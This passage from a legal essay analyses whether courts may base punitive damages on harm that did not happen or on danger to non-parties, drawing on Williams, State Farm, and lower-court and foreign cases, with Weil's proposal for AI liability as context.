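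A court could decide this either way without contradicting the holding of *Williams*. The maker is probably more likely to win, because two of the Court's three reasons apply to people who were only endangered, and its remarks on potential harm also support the maker. The worker's reading is still more than a technicality, because the reason the Court gave first, the lost opportunity to defend, is the one that fits the maker's case worst.

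### Across a state line

Even if a jury may count danger to strangers, it may have to leave out people in other states. In *BMW*, as Colby explains, the Court held that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to victims in other states, at least where the conduct was legal there. *State Farm* extended this to conduct in other states that was unlawful. Without this limit, a single jury could impose its state's policy on the whole country. Breyer repeated the concern in *Williams*, using a ban on cigarettes as his example.

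If the maker sold its system to a thousand plants, the worker's jury could not make it pay for the danger at plants in other states. This limit would not reduce the worker's $100 million, which covers only the plant where he was hurt. The case would be harder if a state border ran through the middle of the town. The maker would argue that 5,000 of the people it endangered lived in another state. The worker would reply that the dangerous plant was in his own state, and that *BMW* and *State Farm* concerned the defendants' conduct in other states.

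For the AI systems Weil has in mind, nearly everyone at risk may live outside the state where the case is tried. A developer might train a model in California, release it everywhere and injure one person in Ohio. If the Ohio jury based damages on the danger to the entire country, it would in effect set the price of releasing that model in all fifty states, but counting only the danger to Ohioans would leave out most of the risk. Neither *BMW* nor *State Farm* involved a single decision that endangered people in every state at once, so they do not settle which approach the Constitution requires.

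### Private revenge or a public price

Colby thought the Court had reached the right result for the wrong reasons. He started from an older objection, that punitive damages punish people as the criminal law does but without its protections. A criminal court must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, cannot force defendants to testify against themselves, and cannot try them twice for the same offence. Colby answered that punitive damages were historically a legal form of revenge, which punished only the private wrong done to the plaintiff. A state that wants to punish a wrong against the public has to use the criminal law.

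One of his historical examples, *Wardrobe v. California Stage Co.* (1857), arose from a stagecoach accident. The trial judge told the jury that it could set an example to prevent reckless driving that put passengers in "great peril". California's highest court reversed the judgment. It objected that the instruction gave jurors the job of securing the public's future safety, and said that the plaintiff was not "a public prosecutor".

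Under Colby's theory, the danger to the town is generally irrelevant, even to reprehensibility, because the jury should ask only how badly the maker treated the worker. Evidence about other people may help to answer that. If a television maker keeps selling a model that it knows has started fires, the earlier fires show how little it cared about its next customer. If the control-system maker ignored warnings about the gas, that might suggest it would ignore warnings about the machinery too. But the worker was treated equally badly whether the town had 100 people or 10,000. Colby acknowledged that this theory is stricter than what the Court wrote, and a lower court would have to follow the Court.

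Colby's theory is much more permissive toward awards that are not meant as punishment. Economists who write about law have long wanted courts to charge companies for the full cost of the harm they do, including harm they would otherwise escape paying for. Under such a rule, a company may continue an activity that is worth more than it costs. Colby argued that a penalty is criminal in nature only if it is meant to stop the conduct altogether, for the public's benefit. A charge equal to the social cost is not meant to stop the conduct, so he thought a state could adopt one without violating *Williams*. He noted that in an earlier case, *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2001), the Court had said that a damages remedy designed for economic efficiency would call for a different constitutional analysis.

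A charge of $100 million for the danger to the town seems to pass Colby's test. If the maker expected to gain $150 million from selling the system to that plant, it could pay the charge and still gain $50 million. Colby was writing mainly about harm that companies had caused and got away with. Charging for harm that never happened goes further, but the purpose is the same.

Several other scholars thought *Williams* had ruled out such awards, because they depend on harm to people outside the lawsuit. Colby granted that this conclusion was understandable if one took the Court's reasoning at face value. Lower courts usually do, so his critics are probably better at predicting how those courts would rule. A state that wanted to rely on his theory could not ask jurors to find the maker reckless and punish it, and then tell an appeal court that the award was only a price.

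### Weil's answer about notice

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objected that Weil's use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate due process. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, an essay also published by LawAI, a legal research institute, accepted that courts are reluctant to allow punitive damages many times larger than compensation. But he argued that some precedents allow it, and that his proposal fits the main purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone would deter too little.

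Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages against companies that were not malicious or reckless. In his AXRP interview, he said the Supreme Court would then have to accept that the companies had adequate notice of what they might owe. He thought this obstacle was "not totally insuperable", but that courts were unlikely to overcome it on their own. He said a state statute warning AI companies in advance might provide much of the notice the Court requires, and it was not clear to him that the Constitution would still bar the awards.

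Dropping the recklessness requirement has opposite effects under the two theories. Under Weil's, it makes it harder to show that the company had notice, because a careful company has less reason to expect a penalty. Under Colby's, it would make the award easier to defend, because an award based on the conduct's cost to other people, without regard to blame, is a price rather than a punishment.

A statute with a formula would address some of the concerns in *Williams*, because companies would know roughly what they risked paying and juries would have a standard to apply. But Oregon presumably could not have saved Mrs Williams's award by announcing in advance that juries would punish tobacco companies for every dead smoker, because Philip Morris would still have had no chance to question those smokers' claims. If the ban also covers people who were only endangered, giving companies notice would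 not lift it.

### What is left for the worker

Even if the worker persuades the court that *Williams* protects defendants only from punishment for injuries that happened, the $100 million award must still be proportionate to the harm, and the Court counts only harm to him for that test. His actual loss is $2 million, so the ratio is 50 to 1.

If the court takes the more cautious view, it will let the danger to the town affect reprehensibility but keep the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in single digits. At 9 to 1, the plaintiff can receive at most $18 million in punitive damages. A court that thought the maker's conduct only moderately bad might have stopped at 1 to 1, or $2 million, so the danger to 10,000 people can add at most $16 million.

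That is too little to make the maker install the $20 million safeguard. Assume, generously, that the safeguard would cut the punitive award from $18 million to $2 million. The system had a 1 in 2 chance of injuring the worker, so before the plant starts up, that $16 million reduction is worth $8 million to the maker. The safeguard also saves the $10 million that the maker would expect to pay for a release before going bankrupt. The total saving is $18 million, which is $2 million less than the safeguard costs.

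The worker can get closer to $100 million by relying on his own possible death, which *Williams* allows. If the court counts that death at its full value, without discounting it for the odds that he would survive, a ratio of 9 to 1 allows $90 million. But this limit would be the same whether the gas had threatened a city of a million people or nobody had lived near the plant.

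## How have lower courts measured harm that did not happen?

The worker can reach a limit of $90 million only if a court counts his death, which did not happen, as a $10 million harm. Lower courts have heard arguments like his since *TXO*, usually from plaintiffs defending an award that far exceeds a small loss. They have tended to ask first whether the worse outcome was likely enough to count. Judges who thought it was have counted the full harm regardless of its probability, and several never put a figure on that harm.

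### A cancelled health policy

Jerome Mitchell was 17 when he applied to Fortis for health insurance in May 2001. A year later he tried to give blood and learned that he had HIV. According to the South Carolina Supreme Court's *Jerome Mitchell, Jr. v. Fortis Insurance Company* (2009), a doctor's assistant wrote the wrong year on a note about the diagnosis, so the diagnosis appeared to predate his application by one day. A Fortis committee that handled 46 cases in about two hours cancelled his policy. A case manager at a free clinic offered to send records that would have shown the mistake, but the Fortis underwriter turned her down. Fortis reinstated the policy in 2004, well after Mitchell had sued.

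The clinic treated him in the meantime, so the worst did not happen. The jury awarded him $150,000 for the bad-faith cancellation and $15 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 100 to 1.

The trial judge defended that award by putting the potential loss at $6 million, the most the policy could have paid out. The state's highest court thought this too speculative and instead used an economist's estimate of the minimum cost of treating Mitchell's HIV over his lifetime, $1,081,189.40. The award was 13.9 times that estimate, which the court held was still too high, so it cut the punitive damages to $10 million, or 9.2 times the estimate. The reduced award was about 67 times Mitchell's actual loss.

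The court preferred the lower figure partly because it was also the minimum Fortis stood to save by dropping him. As in *TXO*, the plaintiff's potential loss matched the gain the defendant hoped for.

A medical expert testified that without treatment Mitchell would develop AIDS in two years and probably die two years after that. The court treated this as evidence of how badly Fortis had behaved, but left the value of his life out of the ratio. If it had counted his death at $10 million, the ratio for the jury's original $15 million award would have been only 1.5 to 1, and the award might have survived. The worker's lawyer could cite *Mitchell* for the principle that potential harm counts, but the court measured that harm by the cost of treatment.

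DRI, an association of defence lawyers, filed a brief in *Jerome Mitchell v. Fortis Insurance Company* (2009) asking for a rehearing on the ground that nobody had argued this measure of potential harm at trial. Justice O'Connor had raised the same objection to the royalties in *TXO*. The objection seems weaker in *Mitchell*, because Mitchell's economist had given the jury the exact figure that the court used.

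### A building that the buyer had no right to

The California Supreme Court case *Lionel Simon v. San Paolo U.S. Holding Company, Inc.* (2005) concerned Simon's attempt to buy an office building from San Paolo, a subsidiary of an Italian bank. In June 1996, they signed a letter of intent with a price of $1.1 million and a promise to negotiate only with each other. San Paolo broke off the talks the next day. There was considerable evidence that it was already negotiating with another group, which bought the building for $1 million.

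A jury found that Simon had no binding contract but that San Paolo had made him a fraudulent promise. It awarded him $5,000, the fee he had paid a lawyer. A second jury set punitive damages at $1.7 million, 340 times the compensation. Simon argued that the building was worth $1.5 million, so he had lost a $400,000 profit, and the punitive award was only about four times that.

The court refused to count the $400,000. Simon had no right to buy the building, so he would not have got it even if San Paolo had never made its false promise. The fraud cost him the lawyer's fee and put nothing else at risk. He also pointed to a $50,000 deposit he might have forfeited, but San Paolo could have taken it only after signing a binding contract, which Simon could then have enforced. The court cut the punitive damages to $50,000, ten times the compensation.

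The court in *Simon* set a general rule for which potential injuries count. The defendant must have been able to foresee the injury, either because it intended the injury or because the injury was "an unintended but reasonably likely risk". So a plaintiff in California does not need to prove a wrongful plan, whereas *TXO* had left unclear whether a plaintiff must. The court reasoned that anyone who runs a likely risk has fair notice that a court may punish them for it.

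The test also requires the harm to follow from the wrong the plaintiff proved, and the plaintiff needs evidence for it. The court cited *Pulla v. Amoco Oil*, a federal case in which an employer searched a worker's credit card records to see whether he was abusing sick leave. The judges there would not count possible harm to his colleagues because he had no evidence that the company had put anyone else's privacy at risk. In guidance accompanying the state's model jury instructions, the California Courts now tell judges to mention potential harm only if there is evidence that the defendant "foreseeably threatened" the plaintiff with harm that compensation would not cover.

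The worker can prove the right sort of harm, since the recklessness that injured him could also have killed him. He would still have to persuade a California judge that a 1 in 10 chance of death was reasonably likely, and the court did not say what probability meets that standard.

### Slight injuries on the road

Levi Hogner drank 16 to 18 beers in about five hours, then turned left into the path of LeRoy Strenke's car in rural Wisconsin. It was Hogner's fifth drink-driving offence. Strenke hurt his back, and the jury awarded him $2,000 in compensation. His lawyer asked for $25,000 in punitive damages, and the jury awarded $225,000.

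In *Strenke v. Hogner* (2005), the Court of Appeals of Wisconsin upheld a $225,000 punitive award that was more than 100 times the compensatory damages, a ratio that would normally be struck down after *State Farm*. The judges upheld the full award because Hogner could have seriously injured or killed Strenke. Without Hogner's "good luck", they wrote, the compensation might easily have been large enough to bring the ratio down to 1 to 1 or 2 to 1. That implies a potential harm of between $112,500 and $225,000, which is far too little for a death. The judges seem to have worked backwards from the award to a loss that would make it look reasonable.

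Wisconsin's highest court had already considered whether Hogner's award was constitutional and had split three to three, so *Strenke* is hardly settled precedent. Courts elsewhere have also disagreed. In *Craig v. Holsey*, a Georgia appeal court upheld $200,000 in punitive damages against another drunk driver, on compensation of about $8,800, because the plaintiff could have died. In *Krysa v. Payne*, a Missouri court went further and upheld $500,000 for a man who had bought a defective truck. His only loss was $18,450, but the judges thought the truck was a significant safety risk. A Texas court refused to do the same for an injured motocross rider, although another rider had suffered the more serious injuries he said he had risked.

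### The oil that stayed in the tanker

The lower courts spent more than a decade on the *Exxon Valdez* case before the Supreme Court set its 1-to-1 ratio. Judge Russel Holland, who presided over the trial, thought the jury's $5 billion award was constitutional. But he reduced it to $4 billion in 2002 because the appeal court had ordered a cut, as he explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's *In Re the Exxon Valdez* (2004). After *State Farm*, he set it at $4.5 billion.

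Holland took account of the oil that had not spilled. According to the California Supreme Court's summary in *Simon*, he reasoned that more oil could have escaped and done "immense and incalculable" further harm if the captain had managed to back the ship off the reef.

Holland left the harm that did not happen out of the ratio. FindLaw's *The Federal Appeals Court Decision Setting the Final Damages Amount* reports that he and the appeal court put the actual harm at $513 million or more, made up of a $287 million verdict and Exxon's earlier settlements. The ratio of the $4.5 billion award to that harm is about 9 to 1. Holland may have gone to the top of the single-digit range partly because of the oil still in the tanks, but he could not use it to go higher.

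Much of the damage from a larger spill could not have counted. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, stressed that the jury could not award anything for harm to the environment, because Exxon had dealt with that in an agreement with the state and federal governments. The case was about commercial fishing. A judge pricing the larger spill would therefore have had to work out how much more the fishermen and other plaintiffs would have lost, excluding environmental harm.

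### The tank car in Gentilly

At about 1:50 a.m. on 9 September 1987, a parked railway tank car caught fire in Gentilly, a residential part of New Orleans. It held 30,000 gallons of butadiene, a flammable chemical that can cause cancer. Leaking gas had spread along the ground until something lit it, possibly a household water heater. The car burned for two days. It could have exploded and destroyed several city blocks, or flown up to a mile. Crews moved away the five other butadiene cars coupled to it in time.

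The railway company CSX had left the cars on its tracks for six and a half hours without inspecting them, although workers had found at least ten leaking tank cars at the same yard in the previous three and a half years. More than 8,000 residents sued together. The jury awarded $2.5 billion in punitive damages against CSX, and the trial judge reduced this to $850 million.

In *In re New Orleans Train Car Leakage Fire Litigation* (2001), the Louisiana Court of Appeal upheld the reduced sum. The judges first compared it with the actual harm. The trial court had so far set compensation for only 20 residents, who typically received some tens of thousands of dollars each, while the punitive damages came to about $105,600 per person. The judges then considered the explosion, which they wrote could have killed or injured hundreds or even thousands of people if it had come before the evacuation.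 They found the cost hard to imagine in financial terms but were sure that it "could easily exceed" $850 million.

No known court award was calculated from a mass catastrophe narrowly avoided, and this ruling comes closest. The appeal court used the possible explosion only to confirm that a sum chosen by somebody else was not too high, and it may not have needed to. If the average resident had lost $30,000, the whole group lost about $240 million, and the ratio of punitive damages to actual loss was roughly 3.5 to 1 without counting any explosion. The potential harm probably helped most with the third *BMW* test. CSX pointed out that the maximum fine for breaking the state's environmental law was only about $1 million, but the judges decided that the other two tests outweighed this.

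The ruling also came before *State Farm* and *Williams*, and no higher court reviewed it. Progressive Railroading's *CSX seeks to settle New Orleans tank-car fire class-action suit* (2001) reported that CSX settled that November on undisclosed terms and said the settlement would cost about 17 cents a share.

*Williams* might not have changed the outcome, however. The people an explosion would have killed were largely the same people who were suing over harm from the smoke and the evacuation, so the danger to the neighbourhood was potential harm to the plaintiffs. If the control system had released just enough gas to make all 10,000 people in the town ill for a day, they could have sued together and argued that the larger release threatened them personally, an argument the worker cannot make when suing alone.

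### Stretching the ratio

Defence lawyers think that many of these rulings are a way of dodging *State Farm*. Goldman and Levin, in *State Farm at Three*, examined 199 decisions from the three years after that case. Their law firm had represented BMW in the Supreme Court. They found that courts now rarely allowed punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation, but complained that several had relied on "dubious notions" of potential harm to avoid cutting an award. The size of the change depends on which harm goes into the ratio:

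| Case | Actual loss | Potential harm considered | Final or upheld punitive award | Ratio to actual loss | Ratio to potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitchell* | $150,000 | $1.08 million in treatment | $10 million | 67 to 1 | 9.2 to 1 |
| *Simon* | $5,000 | $400,000 in profit (refused) | $50,000 | 10 to 1 | None |
| *Strenke* | $2,000 | Serious injury or death, no figure | $225,000 | 113 to 1 | "1:1 or 2:1" |
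| *Craig* | $8,801 | Death, no figure | $200,000 | 23 to 1 | Not calculated |
| New Orleans fire | Tens of thousands of dollars each | Explosion, no figure | $850 million | Perhaps 3.5 to 1 | Not calculated |

Goldman and Levin objected less to counting potential harm in cases like *TXO*, in which somebody stopped the defendant before its scheme could succeed. They objected to counting the harm a worse accident would have caused, and agreed with Judge Andrews, who had dissented in part in *Craig*. He pointed out that almost anyone with more than a trivial physical injury could have died instead. If courts always count the possible death, the ratio of punitive damages to harm stops limiting awards in injury cases.

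This is a good objection to *Strenke*. If the judges had valued Strenke's potential death at $10 million, a ratio of 9 to 1 would have allowed $90 million in punitive damages for a sore back. They avoided that absurd result only because they did not put a value on his death.

Plaintiffs' lawyers reply that the Supreme Court told judges to consider potential harm, and that defence lawyers quote *State Farm* as if it had not. Shernoff's *Develop Evidence of “Potential” Harm*, which advises lawyers who sue insurers, uses the example of an actual loss of $50,000 and a potential loss of $10 million. A ratio of 9 to 1 would support punitive damages of $450,000 based on the actual loss, or $90 million based on the potential loss. Shernoff told lawyers to hire economists and prove the potential loss at trial, so that nobody could later claim it was invented for the appeal. He also advised including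 harm to other possible victims, which has become much riskier since *Williams*.

Both sides probably exaggerate how often the potential-harm argument succeeds. Horvitz & Levy's *South Carolina Supreme Court Cites “Potential Harm” to Support $10M Punitive Damages* (2009), a defence firm's comment on *Mitchell*, says that many plaintiffs raise potential harm but courts rarely uphold an award because of it. In Goldman and Levin's survey, 24 decisions in cases with less than $25,000 in compensation allowed a ratio of 10 to 1 or more. In 23 of them the compensation was $12,000 or less, so the courts could usually rely on *State Farm*'s exception for outrageous acts that cause small losses. The *Strenke* judges also relied on that exception. The worker has $2 million in compensation, so he would have to justify a high ratio by potential harm alone.

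### Full value or nothing

A court could answer Judge Andrews by multiplying the harm from a possible death by its probability. A very unlikely death would then add very little to the ratio. But the judges did not do this in *Mitchell*, *Strenke* or the New Orleans case, and in *Simon* they rejected the potential harm, so its probability did not matter. The $1.08 million in *Mitchell* was a present value. The economist had reduced it because the bills would arrive over many years, but not for the chance that they would never arrive. That made little difference there, because Mitchell was certain to need treatment and had no insurance to pay for it.

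The omission is more striking in the New Orleans case because the judges did consider the odds when they decided whether CSX had been reckless. They said that even if any one tank car was unlikely to leak and catch fire, a single leak could do enormous harm, and an earlier inspection would cost little or nothing. They were essentially comparing expected harm with the cost of care. But when they reviewed the $850 million award, they compared it with the full cost of the explosion and did not mention how likely the explosion had been.

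The court in *Strenke* noted that alcohol-related accidents had injured 10,167 people in Wisconsin in 1998 and killed 388, so about 1 casualty in 27 died. It could have used these figures to value Strenke's chance of dying. At $10 million a life, that chance was worth about $370,000, more than the punitive award. Even at $1 million a life, it was worth $37,000, and the ratio of the punitive award to that amount would have been about 6 to 1. These odds are rough, and Hogner's left turn may have been less dangerous than the average drunken crash. Still, they would have given the court a better reason for the same result, one that did not also justify $90 million.

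If potential harm is not discounted by its probability, the limit on punitive damages depends heavily on whether a judge thinks the worse outcome was likely. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the worker's limit is $90 million if the judge finds a 1 in 10 chance of death reasonably likely, and $18 million if she does not. If she multiplied the harm from his death by its probability and added the resulting $1 million to his actual loss, the limit would be $27 million whether or not she thought death was likely.

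A test of likelihood works even less well for rare disasters. The expected harm from the gas release is 100 times that from the worker's own possible death. Under *Simon* the death might count, but a 1 in 1,000 release almost certainly would not, even if every person in the town were a plaintiff. Under the New Orleans approach the whole $100 billion could count, which is no more sensible. A judge who has only these two options will presumably leave the release out.

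## Is exposure to a danger an injury in itself?

If the danger of a gas release were itself an injury, the people of the town could sue. The lives at risk would be the plaintiffs' own, so *Williams* would not bar their claims, and it would no longer matter whether the worker was beside the machine or at lunch. American, Canadian and British courts have nearly always refused to treat danger as an injury. They let some people recover damages before any harm occurs, but usually for something that costs money now, such as a scan or an operation.

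### Punishment needs a claim to rest on

A plaintiff can recover punitive damages only after winning on a recognised tort, and people who were not hurt cannot win in negligence.

Some torts need no proof of loss, and trespass is the standard example. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), an elderly couple refused to let a company deliver a mobile home across their field. The company's workers cleared a path through the snow and crossed anyway, without damaging anything. The jury awarded $1 for the trespass and $100,000 in punitive damages, and Wisconsin's highest court upheld the award.

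Justice Thomas traced the history of this exception in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). When the Constitution was written, a landowner suing over a trespass only had to allege the violation, but someone suing over a duty owed to the whole community, such as the duty not to overgraze public land, also had to show damage. A duty to keep poison gas away from a town seems closer to the grazing example, though residents might reply that they have a private right in their own bodies, just as they do in their land.

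No gas crossed anyone's boundary. Even a harmless amount drifting onto neighbouring land might not have been enough for liability, because the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, requires proof of harm when an intrusion is only negligent or reckless. Assault needs no physical injury either, but the attacker must intend to strike or frighten somebody. These exceptions mostly apply to people who intended the intrusion or assault, and the maker of the control system intended only to sell it.

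### Dust on the pipes, letters in the drawer

Michael Buckley was a pipefitter for Metro-North, a railway. For three years he spent about an hour of each working day removing asbestos insulation, often covering himself in the dust. One of his experts put his added risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos disease at 1% to 5%, and another at 1% to 3%. Checkups had found no disease. He sued under a federal statute that lets railway workers recover for an "injury" resulting from negligence, and asked for damages for his fear of cancer and for the cost of future checkups. Metro-North conceded it had been negligent.

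Buckley lost on both requests in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). Justice Breyer's majority opinion relied mainly on precedent. With few exceptions, courts had refused damages for distress to people who, like Buckley, had no disease or symptoms. Breyer also gave policy reasons, several of them based on the number of people exposed. By one estimate, 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. If all of them could sue without being ill, companies would face "unlimited and unpredictable liability", and there might be less money left for the people who later fell ill. Jurors would also have to decide whether a man was genuinely distressed that his risk of dying had gone from, say, 23% to 28%. Buckley had kept smoking against his doctors' advice and had not taken a transfer to other work, but it was unclear whether this meant he wasn't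 very frightened.

Breyer admitted that he could not answer these policy questions. He used them only to explain why courts had long refused such claims. The decision interpreted a railway statute, so it did not bind state courts in ordinary tort cases, but several found it persuasive. The U.S. Department of Justice listed rulings from Georgia, Texas and Alabama that had followed it.

*TransUnion* concerned punitive damages directly. TransUnion, a credit agency, sold a service that checked consumers against a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, comparing only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his name matched one on the list. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, while the alerts on the other 6,332 had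 stayed inside the company.

The jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, so about $40 million of the $52 million in punitive damages was for people whose reports had not been sent to any third party. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that these people could not sue for damages in federal court. Justice Kavanaugh compared their files to a defamatory letter that somebody writes and leaves in a desk drawer.

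They argued that the alerts might have gone out at any time. Kavanaugh answered with the example of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue if he hits her, but getting home safely is ordinarily "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". He also noted that nobody had shown that the 6,332 knew about the alerts, so many of them would have learned of their injury only when they were compensated for it. The people in the control-system case are in the same position, because they slept through the danger.

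Under the ruling, a person facing an imminent and substantial risk can still ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to stop. The residents might therefore get a judge to halt the plant until somebody fixed the controls, but they could not collect money after the danger had passed. The Court did not decide whether distress at knowing about a danger could count as harm. The limit comes from the part of the Constitution that sets up the federal courts, so state courts, which hear most tort cases, can decide for themselves who may sue.

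### Lead, lottery machines and scarred lungs

State courts have mostly reached the same result under their own law. From 2008, Chicago replaced more than 900 miles of old water mains. About 80% of the pipes joining the mains to homes were lead, and the work could shake loose the coating that kept the lead out of the water. Gordon Berry's two-year-old granddaughter had raised lead levels in her blood, and one sample of his water contained 30.8 parts per billion, about twice the level at which the Environmental Protection Agency recommends action. But Berry sued on behalf of everyone who had lived in an area where the work took place, without claiming that all of them had drunk contaminated water. He wanted the city to pay for blood tests and new pipes.

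The Illinois Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Berry v. City of Chicago* (2020). Chief Justice Anne Burke wrote that almost anything a person does can create a risk of harm to others. In her view, tort law's main purpose is to compensate people once a risk becomes a harm, not to punish or deter the creation of risk. On that view, punitive damages can be added to a claim for an injury, but they cannot justify a lawsuit when nobody has been injured.

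Berry conceded that risk alone was not enough, but argued that his neighbours' injury was the need for a test. Burke replied that this was "simply another way of saying" that they faced a risk. That reply seems to overlook that a blood test costs money when it is done, whatever it finds. A better objection is that people could create the expense themselves by getting tests out of worry. Courts that allow such claims address this by asking what tests a doctor would order for someone with that exposure.

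The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Atlantic Lottery Corporation v. Babstock* (2020), a case about video gambling machines. The court's *Case in Brief* explains that Babstock wanted the lottery company to warn players about risks including addiction and suicidal thoughts, and to hand over its profits from the machines even if no player could show any loss. The judges unanimously rejected the claim to the profits and disagreed only about a separate claim for breach of contract.

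Veel (2020), in *Waiver of tort is dead, long live waiver of tort!*, quotes the key passage: "There is no right to be free from the prospect of damage". Under this reasoning, a Canadian company that carelessly endangers a town but hurts nobody has not committed the tort of negligence. The court also had a practical concern that if players did not have to prove a loss, the first to win a lawsuit could claim the defendant's entire profit. The maker could similarly object to one worker collecting $100 million for the danger to a whole town.

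For 20 years, British employers compensated workers who developed pleural plaques, patches of scarring on the lining of the lungs, from asbestos. The plaques rarely cause symptoms, but people who have them are more likely to develop fatal diseases. Payments ran up to £15,000, according to the New Law Journal's *Pleural plaques case goes to House of Lords* (2007). The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ended the payments in *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co* (2007).

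The workers exposed to asbestos had scarring (pleural plaques), a risk of disease and considerable worry. Robert Stevens, in a summary to which Oliphant replied in *Johnston v NEI* (2007), reported that none of these counted as an injury in law, alone or together. According to the Insurance Law Monthly's *Pleural Plaques in the House of Lords*, the judges accepted that plaques might be an injury but thought them too trivial to be the "damage" that negligence requires. *Risk and Anxiety* (2008), a law journal article, describes this as part of a restrictive approach that would apply well beyond asbestos cases.

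Another group of British workers without symptoms won their case in 2018. They had made catalytic converters for Johnson Matthey, and platinum salts in the dirty factories had sensitised them, so further contact could cause running eyes, skin irritation and bronchial problems. The company would no longer let them work near the salts. One moved to a job that he told the UK Supreme Court paid much less, and the other two lost their jobs. According to 12KBW, a barristers' chambers, the case confirmed that a bodily change without symptoms is an injury if it causes "a real loss of amenity", meaning a loss in what the person can do or enjoy. Unlike a man with plaques, who could carry on as before, the platinum workers had already lost a kind of work.

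### What a test costs

Several American states make defendants pay for medical monitoring, meaning regular tests after exposure to something that may cause disease. The highest courts of New Jersey, Utah and California had allowed it by 1993, and those of West Virginia, Missouri and Nevada did so later. Massachusetts allows it when the exposure has caused changes in the body that the patient cannot yet feel. In 2022, Vermont's legislature created a monitoring claim for people exposed to toxic substances from large facilities.

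Other states have refused to allow claims based on a higher risk of disease without a present physical injury, two of them in 2023. In *Brown v. Saint-Gobain*, New Hampshire's highest court rejected claims by residents who blamed a factory for PFOA, an industrial chemical, in their drinking water. In *Baker v. Croda*, Delaware's highest court rejected claims by people living near a plant that gave off ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer.

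Monitoring awards are much smaller than the expected harm from the exposure. Buckley asked for $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200. At $10 million a life, a 1% to 5% risk of death has an expected harm of $100,000 to $500,000. His claim was for the cost of the tests, which depends on what clinics charge and hardly at all on how likely he was to die. The Supreme Court still found the sum worrying, because people whom asbestos had actually injured were settling for about $12,500 on average. It also noted that the state courts allowing monitoring had preferred a court-supervised fund to a lump sum, which a plaintiff could spend on something else.

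The town could not use any of these rulings. Since the gas stayed in the tank, doctors would have nothing to look for.

### Fear, and a share of a future loss

Many states do allow compensation for some near misses under an older rule, which lets people recover for fright if a careless defendant put them at immediate risk of physical harm. In *Buckley*, Breyer cited cases in which a train narrowly missed someone and streetcars nearly collided. He also quoted the reason for the rule, that "a near miss may be as frightening as a direct hit". If a steel arm had swung past the worker's head, he might sue for the shock, and if the maker had been reckless, he could ask for punitive damages too. But the jury would be valuing his fright, so the residents, who slept through the danger, would recover nothing.

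Plaintiffs who are already ill can recover damages for fear of a further disease. In *Norfolk & Western Railway v. Ayers* (2003), six retired railway workers had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that makes it hard to breathe. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they could recover for their fear of cancer as part of their pain and suffering. The fear had to be "genuine and serious", a limit that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, later called important in a brief about asbestos claims. The workers did not seek separate damages for their higher risk of cancer, which mattered only as evidence that their fear was reasonable.

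In a few cases, courts have awarded damages for the risk itself. In *Petriello v. Kalman* (1990), a Connecticut doctor perforated a woman's uterus during an operation and damaged her bowel, part of which surgeons had to remove. An expert put her chance of a future bowel obstruction at 8% to 16%. The state's highest court held that she could recover for the obstruction in proportion to its likelihood. If an obstruction would cost her $100,000, she could recover $12,000 for a 12% chance of it.

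The Illinois Supreme Court took the same approach in *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital* (2002), after doctors left a piece of a catheter in a patient and it lodged in her heart. The jury awarded $500,000 for the risk of future injuries such as infection. The court agreed that she could recover for that risk, but ordered a new trial on that sum because the jury had not been properly instructed on how to account for the low probability of the injuries.

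So courts can multiply a possible harm by its probability, though the judges reviewing punitive damages in *Strenke* and the New Orleans fire case did not. But in both *Petriello* and *Dillon*, a botched procedure had already injured the patient. The court that decided *Dillon* also decided *Berry*, and the rule Burke applied in *Berry* is consistent with *Dillon*. Under that rule, a higher risk can increase the damages for a present injury, but is not itself an injury. The patients in *Petriello* and *Dillon* were also still in danger when they came to court. The worker's 1 in 10 chance of dying ended when he survived the accident, so he has no future loss to claim a share of.

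### Valves, pacemakers and cars that work

Shiley, a subsidiary of Pfizer, made an artificial heart valve with a strut that sometimes broke, usually killing the patient. Most of the valves worked, and several courts had dismissed claims from patients whose valves had not broken. In *Bowling v. Pfizer* (1992), a federal judge approved a settlement for these patients. Pfizer and Shiley agreed to pay at least $80 million for medical and psychological consultations and $75 million for research into detecting bad valves and for operations to replace them. Patients whose valves later broke would get separate compensation. Because this was a settlement, it didn't establish that a working valve can be an injury.

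The European Union's highest court made a ruling of this kind in *Boston Scientific v AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015). A manufacturer had discovered that a seal in some of its pacemakers might fail and let the battery run down without warning, and it recommended replacing them. Surgeons took out two patients' pacemakers, and nobody established whether either was faulty. A German health insurer that had paid for the operations sued for the cost, less than €10,000 for both.

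The court held that a pacemaker can be defective just because it belongs to a group with an abnormal risk of failure. It based this on the safety patients are entitled to expect from a device their lives may depend on. The cost of a necessary replacement then counts as damage from a personal injury. The case also involved implanted defibrillators with a magnetic switch that could stick. The court left German judges to decide whether turning the switch off was enough. If it was, the insurer could not recover the cost of an operation.

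This ruling comes closer than any other discussed here to treating an unrealised danger as a legal wrong, but the manufacturer had to pay for surgery, not for the patients' risk of death. If a patient had died of something else before the danger was discovered, there would have been no operation and so nothing to claim.

In cases about cars and tyres, the question is usually whether a hidden defect has made them worth less. A federal appeal court wrote "No injury, no tort" in *In re Bridgestone/Firestone* (2002), a case brought partly by owners whose tyres had never failed. Other courts have let owners claim under contract or consumer-protection law that they paid for a safe car and got a less valuable one. Toyota's 2012 settlement of claims over sudden acceleration included $250 million for people who had sold or returned their cars at reduced prices, including many whose cars had never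 accelerated on their own.

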